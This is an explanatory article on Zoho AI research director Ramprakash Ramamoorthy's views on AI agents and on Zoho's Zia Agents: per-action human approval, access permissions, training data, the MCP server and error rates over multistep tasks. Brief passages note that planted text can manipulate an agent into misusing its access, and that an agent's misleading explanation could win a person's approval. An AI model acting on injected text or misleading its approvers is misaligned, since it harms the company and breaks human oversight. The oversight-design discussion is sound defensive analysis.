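# Ramprakash Ramamoorthy on AI agents and Zoho's Zia Agents

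## Ramamoorthy, Zoho and the Zia Agents products

Ramprakash Ramamoorthy directs AI research at Zoho Corporation, an Indian company that sells business software, and at ManageEngine, the Zoho division that sells tools for managing corporate IT. Since early 2025 he has spoken publicly about AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the steps of a task and carries them out with the help of other programs. An LLM is a model trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Zoho sells these agents under the name Zia Agents, so Ramamoorthy's statements about what an agent should do alone, or how far a company can trust one, also concern his employer's product.

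Zoho was founded in 1996 and has its headquarters in Chennai. In February 2025 it reported more than 18,000 employees, over 850,000 customers and more than 100 products for tasks such as managing sales records, accounting, hiring and running help desks.

In an undated Zoho staff profile, Ramamoorthy recalls starting the company's AI work as an intern and its only engineer. When the profile was written, the team had over 100 engineers and its services handled more than five billion requests a month. He heads the central AI team in Zoho Labs, which works on problems common to many products, and much of his job is helping the heads of individual products build AI into them. He is also responsible for blockchain work, according to his ManageEngine biography, which is also undated.

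Most of this history came before ChatGPT. In *ManageEngine*, a Techitup Middle East interview from around February 2025, he counted twelve years of AI work and mentioned services including forecasting and anomaly detection (flagging unusual readings). Zoho named its in-house AI Zia in 2015 and added a conversational assistant, Ask Zia, in 2018. That background probably explains why he treats the LLM as one tool among several. He often says that many problems don't need one, and he calls choosing the smallest or most specialised model for a job "right-sizing".

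### What he means by an agent

Ramamoorthy gave his fullest early explanation of agents in Arabian Reseller's *Taking a Level-Headed Approach to AI*. He said that people talked a great deal about LLMs through 2024, but the models made no significant impact inside companies, even though those companies already ran their processes on digital tools. He attributed this to the kind of information involved. LLMs are good with unstructured material, such as the transcript of a phone call or the contents of an image. But companies also hold a lot of structured information, meaning records with fixed fields, such as an invoice with an amount, a due date and a customer number, and LLMs didn't work very well with it. He described agents as the "bridge" between the two.

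He illustrated the point with a deliberately silly question. Ask an LLM who the president of the United States is, and have it multiply the president's age by 80. A model on its own has only its training text to go on. In February 2025, a model whose training text stopped in the middle of 2024 would probably have started from Joe Biden, and perfect multiplication would not have saved the answer. (The multiplication was a risk too.)

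An agent answers the same question in steps. It looks up the current president, then the president's age, and passes that age and the number 80 to a calculator function. Donald Trump was 78 at the time, so the calculator would have returned 6,240, and the model would have put that figure into a sentence. The same agent run in December 2026 should answer 6,400 without any retraining of the model, because Trump has since turned 80.

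When an agent opens a web page or does a sum, the language model produces a request that names a function and supplies the inputs. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The model then either produces another request or writes its answer. People in the field call these functions tools or actions, and most of what an agent can do for a business depends on which ones it has.

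Ramamoorthy's business example works the same way. A support ticket is a record of someone's request for help, and one of its fields shows whether the request is still open. No training text contains the number of tickets open at a particular company this morning. An agent with access to the ticketing system can look up the current count and report it.

He gave Techitup Middle East the same explanation and said more about why companies should care. He cited an Economist survey in which 82% of employees didn't want their employers to know they were using LLMs. He concluded that the models should be part of a company's own software, and that agents were a step in that direction. He expected wide adoption within two or three years. Within five, he thought, AI would be as unremarkable in business software as having an app on both iPhone and Android. He used the bridge comparison again in a later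 piece, Dell's *The Difference Between AI Pilots and AI That Scales*, where he says that agents "bridge the nature of LLMs to concrete enterprise information".

Ramamoorthy's explanation of why a company would want an agent is clear and, as far as it goes, right. It is somewhat incomplete on what agents do, because in both of his examples the agent only reads data. A wrong ticket count leaves somebody with a wrong number. But the mechanism that fetches a ticket can also close it, reassign it or email the customer, and mistakes in those actions are harder to undo. Zoho's marketing puts much more emphasis on agents' ability to act. Its first Zia Agents announcement uses "autonomous" in the headline and repeatedly in the text, while Ramamoorthy doesn't use the word in either of these two interviews.

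### From preview to product

In that first announcement, on 4 February 2025, Zoho previewed three connected products. Zia Agents were ready-made agents for jobs such as account manager, HR assistant and IT help desk. Zia Agent Studio let customers build their own agents with little or no code, using Zoho's existing actions, the customer's data and a choice of language models. Agent Marketplace let Zoho, its partners and outside developers publish agents for other companies to install. Zoho first opened the products to a limited set of customers and planned to add more each month.

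The next release, on 17 July 2025, was much larger. Zoho launched more than 25 ready-made agents, including one that ranked job applicants for a vacancy and one that estimated the chance of winning a sale (Zoho, 2025). Several were specific to India and verified documents such as voter IDs and driving licences. Customers could now use Agent Studio to build an agent entirely from written instructions, with code as an option, and could draw on over 700 actions across Zoho's products. The finished agent could run by itself, at the click of a button, when a rule fired, or when someone called on it during a customer conversation.

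Zoho also announced its own language model, Zia LLM, in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 2.6 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All three were small for 2025. Zoho trained them for particular office tasks, such as extracting structured data from documents, summarising, and writing code. In July it was still testing them internally. Customers could also connect outside models, including ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek.

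The last major part was a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. Agent Studio lets agents built by Zoho's customers use Zoho's actions, and the MCP server makes those actions available to agents from elsewhere, within the permissions the customer has set. At launch, the server covered a little over 15 Zoho tools.

Zia Agents took longer to reach customers than Ramamoorthy had expected. In February 2025 he told Techitup Middle East that a few selected customers had the studio and that general availability should come in June. In July Zoho was still working through a waiting list and had moved the date to the end of the year. ServiceDesk Plus, ManageEngine's help desk product, got general availability around the start of April 2026, judging by the training date in ManageEngine's *Introducing Zia AI Agents in ServiceDesk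 Plus Cloud*. That release covered only the top edition, and customers on the Canadian and Chinese data centres still had early access. A delay of about ten months is not especially serious in enterprise software, but it means that his early 2025 remarks are about agents that very few customers had tried.

On 21 May 2026 ManageEngine announced the rollout of Zia Agents across its whole IT management suite, from help desks to security operations, along with "master" agents that pass work to specialised ones. In September Zoho launched Zia Chat, a single chat window across its applications where users can hand multi-step jobs to Zia Agents, according to Business Standard's *Zoho launches Zia Chat, enters vertical SaaS with seven industry apps* (2026). Zoho added Blended Agents in November 2026.

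### One agent, start to finish

*Agentic AI in Desk*, a help page for Zoho's customer support product, Zoho Desk, gives the clearest description of a single Zia agent at work. The agent, the Support Specialist, answers customers' emails.

Zoho gives the example of a bank customer who emails to ask how to apply for a housing loan. Zoho Desk turns the email into a ticket. The agent starts work when it becomes the ticket's owner, which can happen through an administrator's assignment rule, such as one that sends all high-priority tickets to the Support Specialist. It processes the ticket's text and searches the bank's knowledge base of help articles and FAQs. Loan applications are routine and the bank has articles about them, so the agent drafts a reply from those articles and sends it.

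If the knowledge base has nothing relevant, the agent doesn't reply to the ticket. It leaves a private comment, "Stepped away from ticket due to lack of available help article", and removes itself as owner, which returns the ticket to the pool for a human to handle. It does something similar if the ticket has no valid email address.

The Support Specialist works only on tickets that arrive by email, ignores images and attachments, and can take only predefined actions. After it stops handling a ticket, the customer's own assignment rules may assign the ticket back to it, and Zoho warns that this can create a loop.

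This agent only partly fits Ramamoorthy's description of agents as a bridge. It answers from help articles, which are the kind of loose text LLMs could already handle, and uses little structured data beyond the customer's address, the owner field and the ticket's status. It counts as an agent mostly because it sends the email and changes the owner. Other Zia agents fit the description better. ManageEngine's list for ServiceDesk Plus includes one that creates users, manages groups and disables accounts in Microsoft Entra ID, the directory that controls who can log in to a company's systems. That agent works entirely on structured records, and its mistakes could lock people out.

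Zoho's help page lists the agent's model as GPT-4o Mini and elsewhere refers to a mini version of GPT-4.1. Both are OpenAI models. Ramamoorthy had complained to Techitup Middle East that many software companies just resell computing power or OpenAI's services, and had offered Zoho's own technology as the alternative. At least one of Zoho's flagship agents has therefore relied on the kind of arrangement he was criticising, although the help page is undated and may describe a stage before Zia LLM was ready for customers.

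### What kind of evidence this is

Ramamoorthy's views on agents are scattered across trade press interviews, analysts' summaries and company material. The setting is usually friendly. Fernando (2024) filmed *Interview with Ramprakash Ramamoorthy of ManageEngine* at ManageEngine's own user conference in the Middle East. The later Arabian Reseller interviewer asked him how his company helps others overcome the challenges of deploying AI, which invited him to promote the company. Dell, which published his later remark about bridging, supplies servers to Zoho.

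Analyst coverage is only slightly more independent of Zoho. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Zoho Unveils Zia LLM, No‑Code Agent Studio, and Open Agent Interoperability*, mostly restates the July release, but adds his own judgement that Zoho will have to demonstrate its commitment to model safety and governance to win customers' trust. His firm, Futurum, discloses that it does or has done business with many technology companies.

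Three of the sources are undated. The Arabian Reseller interview is almost certainly from early 2025, after 4 February, because Ramamoorthy refers in it to the agent studio as a recent announcement and compares AI usage in 2023 and 2024. For Techitup Middle East, the only clue is his phrase "as of February 2025". Dell's piece mentions the 700 actions and the three sizes of Zia LLM, so it can't be from before July 2025.

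The interviews are still good evidence of what Ramamoorthy thinks, or at least of what he is willing to tell customers, but they are poor evidence of whether the agents work. The remarks that deserve the most weight are the ones that don't help sell the product. For example, he told Techitup Middle East that AI might not be the right choice for automating a bank's credit decisions. Around the same time, in February 2025, Zoho was offering a loan approval agent as an example of what customers could build in Agent Studio.

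## Which actions a person should approve

Beyond his doubt about credit decisions, Ramamoorthy gave a more general rule in another undated interview, Arabian Reseller's *Agentic AI*. Asked how much autonomy agents should have and where humans should stay involved, he said agents should defer to human approval for "risky operations such as updating databases or merging code" and act independently where that is safe. To make this work, he wants companies to define an automation level for each action, meaning how far it may go without a person.

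So the company decides separately for each action, and one agent can have several levels. For example, it might look up an order on its own but need permission to refund it. This is fairly easy to build, because ordinary software runs the functions that the model requests. That software can hold a request, show it to a person and run it only after the person clicks "approve". The model can't release the request itself, although a misleading explanation from it might persuade the person to click.

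His two examples are risky for somewhat different reasons. Merging code means adding a programmer's change to the version the whole team shares. A team can usually reverse a bad merge in minutes, but by then the change may have reached every customer. A bad database update might affect only one record, but the old value may be lost unless somebody kept a backup.

Ramamoorthy presumably uses "updating databases" to mean large or direct changes to important records, but he doesn't say so, and he offers no general test for which actions are risky. Taken literally, the phrase covers almost everything a business agent does, including closing a ticket. It even covers the step in which Zoho Desk's Support Specialist removes itself as a ticket's owner, which people wouldn't want to approve by hand.

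### Repairs that can't wait

In the same interview, with Arabian Reseller, Ramamoorthy lists things agents do well, and several involve acting quickly. He says agents can predict a system failure and "automatically implement preventive measures", detect odd behaviour on a network and correct it in real time, or move computing capacity to where it is needed. He also defines agentic AI by its ability to operate autonomously, a word he had avoided in the two interviews from early 2025.

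It isn't clear how his rule classifies these actions. Suppose that at 3 a.m. an agent detects an employee's laptop encrypting files on a shared drive, a typical sign of ransomware. Cutting the laptop off from the network is drastic, but if the agent has to wait for an administrator to wake up, the company may lose the files.

The two halves of the interview are consistent if a person can approve a kind of action in advance. For example, the company could let the agent disconnect any single laptop but require it to ask before disconnecting a server. That is probably the best reading of "automation level". The company would then have to weigh the harm from waiting for approval against the harm from a mistake, but Ramamoorthy doesn't discuss the harm from waiting.

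### A failed update, step by step

In a more ordinary case, a security update fails overnight on 300 of a company's 2,000 laptops, and an agent picks up the ticket. The actions below are sorted by whether staff can undo them and how many people they affect. This sorting is an illustration, not Ramamoorthy's own.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Automation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the update logs | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Agent acts alone |
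| Draft a diagnosis | Yes, by discarding it | Whoever reads it | Agent acts alone |
| Restart one laptop | Not if unsaved work is lost | One person | Alone if nobody is using it, otherwise ask the user |
| Install a new patch on all 300 | Slowly, and perhaps not remotely | 300 people | An administrator approves |

The action in the last row needs a person's approval mainly because it affects 300 laptops. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. No AI agent was involved, but an agent with permission to patch a whole fleet could cause a similar failure on a smaller scale. The administrator could approve the patch for five laptops first, then for the rest if those five still worked the next day.

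The draft diagnosis is harmless on its own, but the administrator will probably rely on it when deciding about the patch. If the agent blames a full disk when the update clashes with the company's VPN software, the administrator may approve the wrong repair even after careful review.

Setting levels action by action also leaves a gap. An agent that may restart any one idle laptop can restart all 300, one after another, without exceeding its level. The company therefore also needs to limit how often the agent acts, for example to five restarts an hour. Ramamoorthy's rule doesn't exclude such a limit, but someone who followed his wording closely could miss it.

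### Why he wants a person there

In the Arabian Reseller interview, Ramamoorthy justifies approval as a way to minimise risk. On that view, a company should need less approval as agents make fewer mistakes. Someone might also want approval so that a person is accountable for the decision. That reason would still apply even if the agent were almost always right, much as a company director still signs accounts that a competent accountant has prepared.

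Some evidence suggests that he also holds the second view. In an account published by the consulting firm Frost & Sullivan of a conversation with him at Zoho's 2026 analyst event in Austin, the firm's analyst Mohamed Alaa Saayed describes him as optimistic about AI in business but cautious about "overstated narratives" of full autonomy. In Saayed's summary, today's models are useful within a well-defined business setting but are no substitute for human accountability. The wording is Saayed's, so the word "accountability" alone is weak evidence of Ramamoorthy's view. The summary also covers only today's models, and Ramamoorthy could change his mind about later ones.

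His September 2025 remarks to the Indian news agency PTI are less useful here because he wasn't talking about approvals. In Rediff Money's *AI, LLMs & Critical Thinking* (2025), which carries the PTI story, the reporter paraphrases him as believing that human reasoning and critical thinking will remain essential. This fits with keeping people in charge of risky actions, but his quoted words are mostly career advice. He compares two people competing for a project, one who uses Google search and one who doesn't, and tells workers to try LLMs and learn "where it could help, and where it could not".

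### What ManageEngine promises

ManageEngine's marketing emphasizes autonomy instead. In its May 2026 release, the company said that Zia Agents "can orchestrate and execute tasks without the need for intervention" and described a shift from assistance to "autonomous execution". On a product page, it invites customers to trust a network of agents to finish complex work "without your team lifting a finger".

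Rajesh Ganesan, ManageEngine's chief executive, gave a more careful example when he discussed the same rollout in Techstrong TV's *AI Agents for IT Operations*. According to the site's summary, the software collects alerts from 20 sources and shows the IT team which fix to try first. Once a human approves, the agent can carry out the repair by itself. This is very close to Ramamoorthy's rule that a person decides whether the agent should start the work.

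The two statements don't strictly conflict, since an agent that can run without intervention can also wait for approval. But the capabilities the release details are much more modest than its opening suggests. Most of the ready-made agents it describes for managing laptops and other devices investigate problems or recommend actions. One sorts security events and suggests next steps for an analyst, and another diagnoses a faulty device when a ticket arrives. For a machine with a failed update, the agents supply an analysis and troubleshooting steps. In the example of the 300 laptops, an agent like this would get only as far as the second row of the table.

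Other agents go further. ManageEngine lists one for ServiceDesk Plus that works to resolve new tickets without a technician and escalates those it can't. Another drafts help articles from resolved tickets and publishes them automatically. A wrong article will mislead readers until somebody notices, even though anyone with access can take it down.

In early 2025 Ramamoorthy told Techitup Middle East that with AI "the marketing has been ahead of reality". His employer, Zoho, uses the phrase "without the need for intervention", which is a reasonable example of what he meant.

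### Which approvals are on by default

According to Zoho's *Creating Agents*, a customer builds an agent in Zia Agent Studio by writing its instructions, attaching reference documents, choosing its tools and setting its guardrails, which are rules restricting what it may write or do. Every agent comes with two guardrails, one that monitors replies for bias and one that prevents toxic language. These are sensible defaults, but neither would stop an agent from deleting the wrong customer record.

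According to Zoho's *Frequently Asked Questions*, customers can turn on custom guardrails and write up to ten do's and ten don'ts, which take priority over the agent's other instructions. A company could use one to forbid deletions unless a manager has agreed. But this rule would be in ordinary language and depend on the agent applying it correctly, so it would be weaker than software that holds the request until the manager approves it. None of the four steps includes an approval setting for each tool, which is the setting most obviously needed to follow Ramamoorthy's rule. Zoho recommends backing up the data when an agent can write, update or delete it.

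ManageEngine tells customers that they can "add human checkpoints anywhere" in ServiceDesk Plus, but customers have to decide where. *Getting Started with Zia Agents (ServiceDesk Plus Cloud)* also leaves it to them to write the rules for escalation and for what an agent should do when it is unsure. This could take some time, because one agent there can have up to 100 tools. ManageEngine's better advice is to use ordinary rule-based automation wherever that is enough, because it is more predictable and cheaper. Ramamoorthy similarly prefers the smallest model that can do a job.

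The process Zoho describes for its ready-made Support Specialist has no approval step. Once an administrator enables the agent, it drafts and sends replies itself, according to Zoho's *FAQs*. Zoho does say that customers should consider human oversight in sensitive contexts, among other things, before they deploy it. Zoho also notes that disabling the agent does not undo the actions it has already taken on tickets.

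A simpler way to keep a person involved is to leave out the risky tool. Zoho's *Sleep-aid and wellness brand builds a custom Zia agent* describes a company that wanted draft replies for its staff to review. Its agent runs whenever a new ticket or customer response arrives, and has one tool to fetch the latest email thread and another to save a draft reply. Because the agent has no tool for sending email, a member of staff has to send each reply. Zoho suggests this arrangement for support teams with strict rules on refunds, cancellations and subscriptions. It achieves what Ramamoorthy asks for without an approval setting, but only if the company thinks to leave the tool out.

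Zoho's Blended Agents bring human checks closer to the agent's normal work. They can hand a conversation to staff, and staff can pause an operation to check or approve it. If staff have to start the pause, it only helps when someone is watching at the right moment, and at 3 a.m. probably nobody is. If the action itself required approval, the request would wait until staff could review it in the morning.

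### Whether people read what they approve

All of this assumes that the person pays attention. Someone who gets a hundred requests a day, nearly all of them fine, will tend to approve them without reading them. The company will then have records of human approval for many actions that nobody evaluated.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, normally asks before it edits files or runs commands. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and gave approval fatigue as a reason for letting software make more of the decisions. The users were not necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. But another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that full automatic approval was more common among experienced users, who used it in over 40% of sessions, compared with about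 20% for new users.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That is mildly encouraging for a feature like the pause in Blended Agents, but a help desk worker with forty other tickets open is unlikely to watch as closely as a programmer at their own screen.

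Ramamoorthy could fairly reply that his rule reserves approval for a few risky actions. Anthropic's study of agents built on its models gives this some support. Only 0.8% of the actions it examined appeared to be irreversible, although a Claude model classified them. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day, a person spending 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to approve them all. Approving only the eight that appeared irreversible would take four minutes, so the person could spend much longer on each.

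But the share of risky actions depends on the agent's job. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is most of what the Support Specialist does. If a company required approval for every reply, its staff would be back to clicking through a long queue. It would do better to let the agent answer routine questions alone, such as how to apply for a loan, and hold back replies that promise money or change an account. The reviewer also needs evidence to check the request against. For the 300 laptops, the administrator needs to see the error lines from the logs next to the agent's diagnosis, because someone who sees only the diagnosis can't tell that it is wrong.

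## What an agent is allowed to see and change

Ramamoorthy's other limit is that an agent should have access only to the information its user may see. This limit applies before anyone has to approve an action, so nobody has to stop an agent from reading, for example, a payroll record it can't open.

Ghatak interviewed Ramamoorthy about this in *Why Enterprise AI won’t be Plug-and-Play*, for the Indian technology magazine Dataquest. The interview probably dates from mid-2025, since Ramamoorthy gives spending figures up to June of that year. He called search a neglected part of business AI and said it provides both context and guardrails. Laying out the steps shows why search can serve as a guardrail.

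Suppose a payroll manager and a sales representative each ask an agent what the sales team earns. The software first runs a search, which checks who is asking and leaves out every record that person couldn't open themselves. The model receives only the remaining records and writes its answer from them, so the payroll manager gets a figure for the team and the sales representative gets at most their own salary. In Ramamoorthy's example, an agent he installs "can't peek into your payroll or appraisal data", even if you both work for the same company.

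Ramamoorthy's best argument about agents is probably that ordinary software should check access, as with approvals, so that keeping salaries secret doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

He described the same separation between departments, which each have their own access controls, and between customers, which each have their own AI instance. In the same interview he urged companies to break down the silos between their systems. The two aims are compatible because connected systems can still check each user's rights, but the permissions then have to be correct. If somebody mistakenly shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company years ago, perhaps nobody has noticed, but an agent's search could find it in seconds and treat it as open to everyone.

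### Whether Zoho trains models on customers' data

Limits on search protect only information that reaches the model through search. Access permissions don't apply to what a model has stored in its parameters, so a model trained on payroll records might reproduce some of them for anyone who uses it. Zoho's training practices therefore affect confidentiality within a company as well as between customers.

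Ramamoorthy has made conflicting statements about how Zoho trains its models. He told Dataquest that they are "trained independently per customer" and that each instance learns only from that customer's data. He said an insurance firm's years of records would not help a competitor that signed up today. But in *Zoho's $20-mn AI bet*, Agarwal (2025) reported on 17 July that Ramamoorthy and Zoho's chief executive, Mani Vembu, had both confirmed that Zoho used no customer data in training. According to Agarwal, the models learned from open-source and publicly available datasets. The two interviews date from about the same time, so a change of policy is unlikely to explain the conflict.

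Later company statements take the stricter position. ManageEngine said it trains no AI model on customer data (Tarre, 2026, *ManageEngine rolls out autonomous AI agents across suite*). Zoho's *Zia Privacy Principles*, which covers only its file storage product, WorkDrive, also rules out using customers' files, prompts or outputs to improve its models.

Frost & Sullivan's *How Zoho is building contextual privacy first AI for real business workflows* (2026), the account of his conversation in Austin, comes closest to clarifying this. It reports him as saying that Zoho doesn't use customer data to train "general" AI models. The wording is the analyst's, but "general" leaves room for small models that learn from a single customer. Such models are common; a sales forecast, for example, has to learn from the company's own past sales. Annand and Randall's *From Digital Maturity to AI Value*, which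 summarises another 2026 interview with him, notes that ManageEngine also uses software that detects when a system departs from its steady state. Such software presumably has to learn from a network to recognise that network's steady state.

Zoho probably doesn't train its language models on any customer's data, but does train its forecasting and anomaly models on each customer's data separately. If so, Ramamoorthy was imprecise when he spoke to Dataquest, and ManageEngine's statement is too broad. Neither he nor Zoho appears to have explained it this way. In all the versions, Zoho doesn't use one customer's records to train a model for another.

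Customers can also choose an outside model instead of one Zoho hosts, which sends their data to another company. Zoho's *Settings* lists the hosted models as versions of Qwen and GLM. In WorkDrive, the outside provider's terms govern how the provider handles the data and whether it trains on that data. CodeStringers, a consultancy that sets up Zoho software, warns that a default administrator profile in Zoho's sales software has every model ticked, including the outside ones. An agent that follows all of a customer's internal permissions could therefore still send the customer's records to another company.

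### Giving the agent its own account

In the payroll example, the user is clearly the person asking. An agent that starts work when a sales lead arrives has no one asking, but it still needs someone's permissions. Zoho CRM, the company's program for sales records, offers two ways to supply them.

The older method deploys the agent through a "connection", a stored authorisation to use the program. Zoho says the CRM then logs the agent's actions under the name of the user who deployed it and keeps no separate log for the agent. If an administrator deployed an agent that reassigned 200 leads, the log would show the administrator reassigning them.

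The newer way is to deploy the agent as a "digital employee". It gets its own account in Zoho Directory, the company's list of users, with an email address, a role and a profile. The role sets which records the agent can reach, and the profile sets what it can do with them. For example, an administrator could let it read and update leads but not delete them. The log then shows the agent's own name. Microsoft also offers directory identities for agents.

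BetaKit's *When form follows function, agentic AI works for businesses*, an article that Zoho sponsored, overstates when it describes every Zia agent as having such an identity, because agents deployed through a connection work under somebody else's name. Zoho supports digital employees only in standalone CRM plans, and its *Components of Zia Agents* describes a phased rollout that may not have reached all customers. In the BetaKit article, Chandrashekar Lalapet Srinivas Prasanna (LSP), the head of Zoho Canada, says companies should treat agents "as individuals with permissions and access", which is good advice. But he also says of access rights for agents, "Today, that does not exist", and adds that Zoho is working on it.

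A separate account also departs somewhat from Ramamoorthy's rule, because the agent has the access an administrator chose for it, which may be more than the person using it has. Suppose a trainee presses a button that starts an agent with access to every deal, and the agent writes a summary into a record the trainee can open. The trainee can then read information that the search boundary would have withheld. The safest fix is to give the agent no more access than the least privileged person who can start it. According to Zoho's *Digital Employees*, administrators have to change an agent's role in Zia Agents because the CRM's user page restricts this.

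Administrators also choose the agent's tools and set each connection's "scopes", the kinds of access it allows. These limits hold whatever the model does, unlike written guardrails. ManageEngine advises customers to put critical restrictions in guardrails, but blocking the agent's account from salary records protects them better than a rule against mentioning salaries. Zoho masks only "basic" personal information and leaves the rest to the customer.

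Zoho gives the most senior administrators a list of the requests an agent makes to other programs, so they can check them afterwards. ManageEngine goes further and says that every action is logged and "every decision is traceable". A log can show when an agent changed a record's owner, but somebody still has to work out whether the change was right.

Ramamoorthy's advice on access is sensible and fairly standard. In CIO Influence's *CIO Interview with Ramprakash Ramamoorthy, Director of AI Research, ManageEngine*, he recommends attaching permissions to roles, granting and revoking access automatically, keeping detailed logs and reviewing the rules as the organisation changes. He was talking about access in general, but all of this applies to agents. Zoho Desk's ready-made agents fit the advice badly in one respect, because according to Zoho, only the administrator who enabled them has full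 access to disable them or change their permissions. If that person is unavailable when an agent starts sending customers wrong answers, the rest of the team may have to wait to stop it.

### When the access is allowed and the action is wrong

Permissions decide what an agent can reach, but an agent can still use permitted access badly. CodeStringers' *The Zoho MCP Server Opens Your Estate to Outside Agents* gives the example of a sales manager whose profile probably lets her delete leads in bulk. She never does, because she can see what would happen. Whoever set up her profile implicitly relied on her judgement, and an agent with the same profile would have her permission to delete leads but not her judgement. CodeStringers sells help with this sort of problem, but its point is still valid.

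An agent can also do harm with information it is allowed to read. Suppose an HR director asks an agent to email a team about new working hours. The agent searches for information about the team, finds its appraisals, and writes that the late shift will suit everyone except Arun, who is on a performance plan. The director is allowed to read the appraisals and send the email, so no permission check fails. Ramamoorthy's boundary applies to the person the agent works for, not to the people who receive the email. Someone who read the draft before it went out would probably catch the mistake, which is one reason to want approval as well as permissions.

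The boundary also gives less protection when an agent's user has more access. A finance chief's agent can reach most of the sensitive data that the boundary keeps from a junior employee's agent. In one of its IT products, ManageEngine limits Zia Agents to administrators. This prevents junior staff from misusing the agents, but it gives the agents to the people whose accounts can do the most damage. Someone can also plant text in an email or web page that manipulates an agent into misusing its legitimate access.

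The usual remedy is to give an agent less access than its user, which security specialists call least privilege. Microsoft's Mike Yeh urged companies to restrict agents' access to sensitive systems, according to Business Standard's *AI agents must be given limited access to network* (2026). The only limit Ramamoorthy described to Dataquest is the user's own access rights. The HR director's agent needed only names, email addresses and the new timetable, and if its access had been limited to those, it couldn't have mentioned Arun's appraisal.

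### AppOS and "vibe coding with brakes"

Ramamoorthy wants the same controls to cover software that customers write for themselves. In February 2026, Zoho previewed AppOS, a framework for building business applications on its platform. Annand and Randall report that Ramamoorthy calls it "vibe coding with brakes". Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI model and largely accepting the code it produces.

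Someone in finance might ask a model for an app to handle expense claims. The app needs a login, a rule about who can see whose claims, and a record of changes. The finance worker knows how claims should work but may not think to ask for the rule about access, and without it any employee could read the chief executive's claims. In AppOS, the app would inherit the company's existing identities, permissions and business rules, so the finance worker would write only the part about expenses.

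Vembu promised that business rules would run the same way everywhere and that companies would enforce standards centrally, according to Constellation Research's *Zoho previews AppOS ahead of enterprise app avalanche* (2026). This is a sound idea, because people who build apps in a hurry tend to forget about access control. These controls help less with other errors. For example, an expenses app could inherit the correct permissions and still pay every claim twice.

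Central rules also mean that one mistake can spread. Forrester's *ZohoDay 2026* (2026) warns that the platform layer becomes the "primary risk surface", particularly for identity and data access. If an administrator gives one role too much access in AppOS, every app that relies on that role could inherit the error, though the administrator would only have to fix it in one place. Info-Tech Research Group expected AppOS to become generally available in the second half of 2026, but Zoho doesn't appear to have announced this by early December.

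### When the agent belongs to someone else

Zoho's MCP server lets outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT use Zoho's programs, and whose identity they use matters even more here. By default, each person signs in with their own account and the agent works within that person's permissions, which is close to Ramamoorthy's rule.

Zoho also offers "Authorization via Connection", in which a customer's Super Admin, its most powerful user, signs in once and shares the resulting access tokens (digital keys) with trusted colleagues. Zoho intends this mainly for other companies' tools, but customers can use it for Zoho's own tools too. CodeStringers points out that every agent action then runs with the Super Admin's rights, no matter who requested it. A new sales assistant's copy of Claude could search the whole customer database and still be respecting "user permissions", because the permissions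 it used would be the Super Admin's.

Leaving risky tools off the server limits an outside agent too. CodeStringers describes a read-only server for Zoho CRM, which would be enough for an agent that only writes reports. Zoho warns customers to guard the server's web address like a password and lets them replace it if it leaks.

Salesforce, a much larger seller of sales software, is stricter. According to its *Security Best Practices*, an outside agent always has the permissions of the named person who authorised it, and the log records its actions under that person's name. This is less convenient for a company that wants one shared setup, but a shared Super Admin login grants a lot of access for the sake of convenience.

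Ramamoorthy told Dataquest that Zoho runs both the search and the model. An outside agent weakens that arrangement, even with individual logins. Zoho can still decide which records to release, but a model in another company's product then processes them, and the guardrails a customer wrote in Agent Studio don't apply to an agent built elsewhere. Zoho's log may show that the agent fetched 400 customer records, but not where it sent them.

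## How reliable he thinks agents are

In early 2025, Ramamoorthy told Techitup Middle East that all large language models "typically achieve only 80-90% accuracy". He advised companies to start with problems where about 80% is enough. He thinks credit decisions need 100%, which is why he had doubts about using AI for them.

He named no benchmark, so the figure is hard to interpret. The same model might be right 99% of the time when copying due dates from invoices and half the time when answering difficult tax questions. His figure is probably best read as a rough warning to expect some wrong answers and to choose work where some errors are acceptable.

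It works fairly well as a rule for choosing work. Suppose a model sorts 100 support tickets and sends 20 to the wrong team. If each takes a minute to pass on, the company loses 20 minutes but still saves the time of sorting all 100 by hand. If a model decides 100 loan applications and gets 20 wrong, some people can't buy a house they could have afforded, and the bank lends to others who can't repay.

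But no loan officer or scoring formula is 100% accurate on credit decisions, because nobody can know who will lose their job next year. A better reason for caution is that lending mistakes are expensive and may take years to show up.

By September 2025 Ramamoorthy was describing banks as enthusiastic customers. In SecurityBrief Australia's *Zoho backs smaller enterprise LLMs for AI future* (2025), he says the fastest growth is in agents that verify the documents people submit with loan applications. He hasn't contradicted himself, because verifying a payslip is different from deciding on a loan. But unless a person reviews the rejections, an agent that wrongly rejects a payslip may end the application as surely as one that refuses the loan.

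### What 90% means over several steps

An agent usually has to get several things right in a row. To handle a refund, it might identify the customer, find the order, check the refund policy, work out the amount and write the reply.

The calculation below is an illustration, not Ramamoorthy's own. It assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the agent completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

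| Success rate per step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

So even at the top of Ramamoorthy's range, the agent would get only 59% of refunds right. If a human reviewer catches and corrects four errors in five, the success rate for each step rises from 90% to 98%, and the agent completes all five steps about 90% of the time. But the reviewer has to check every step, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

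The assumptions are probably too pessimistic. Mistakes tend to cluster in hard cases. If one refund in ten is so confusing that the agent fails at every step, and the other nine are easy, then each step succeeds 90% of the time and 90% of refunds still succeed. Agents can also recover from some mistakes. If a search finds no order, the agent may try another spelling of the customer's name, but if it refunds $500 instead of $50, nothing similar alerts it to the mistake.

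### The help desk and the leave calendar

Ramamoorthy's main remedy for unreliable AI is to connect a company's data and processes first. His best evidence comes from Zoho's own legal help desk, which was overloaded because Zoho was selling to larger customers. According to Frost & Sullivan, Zoho tested agents there and found that giving users a chatbot didn't achieve much by itself.

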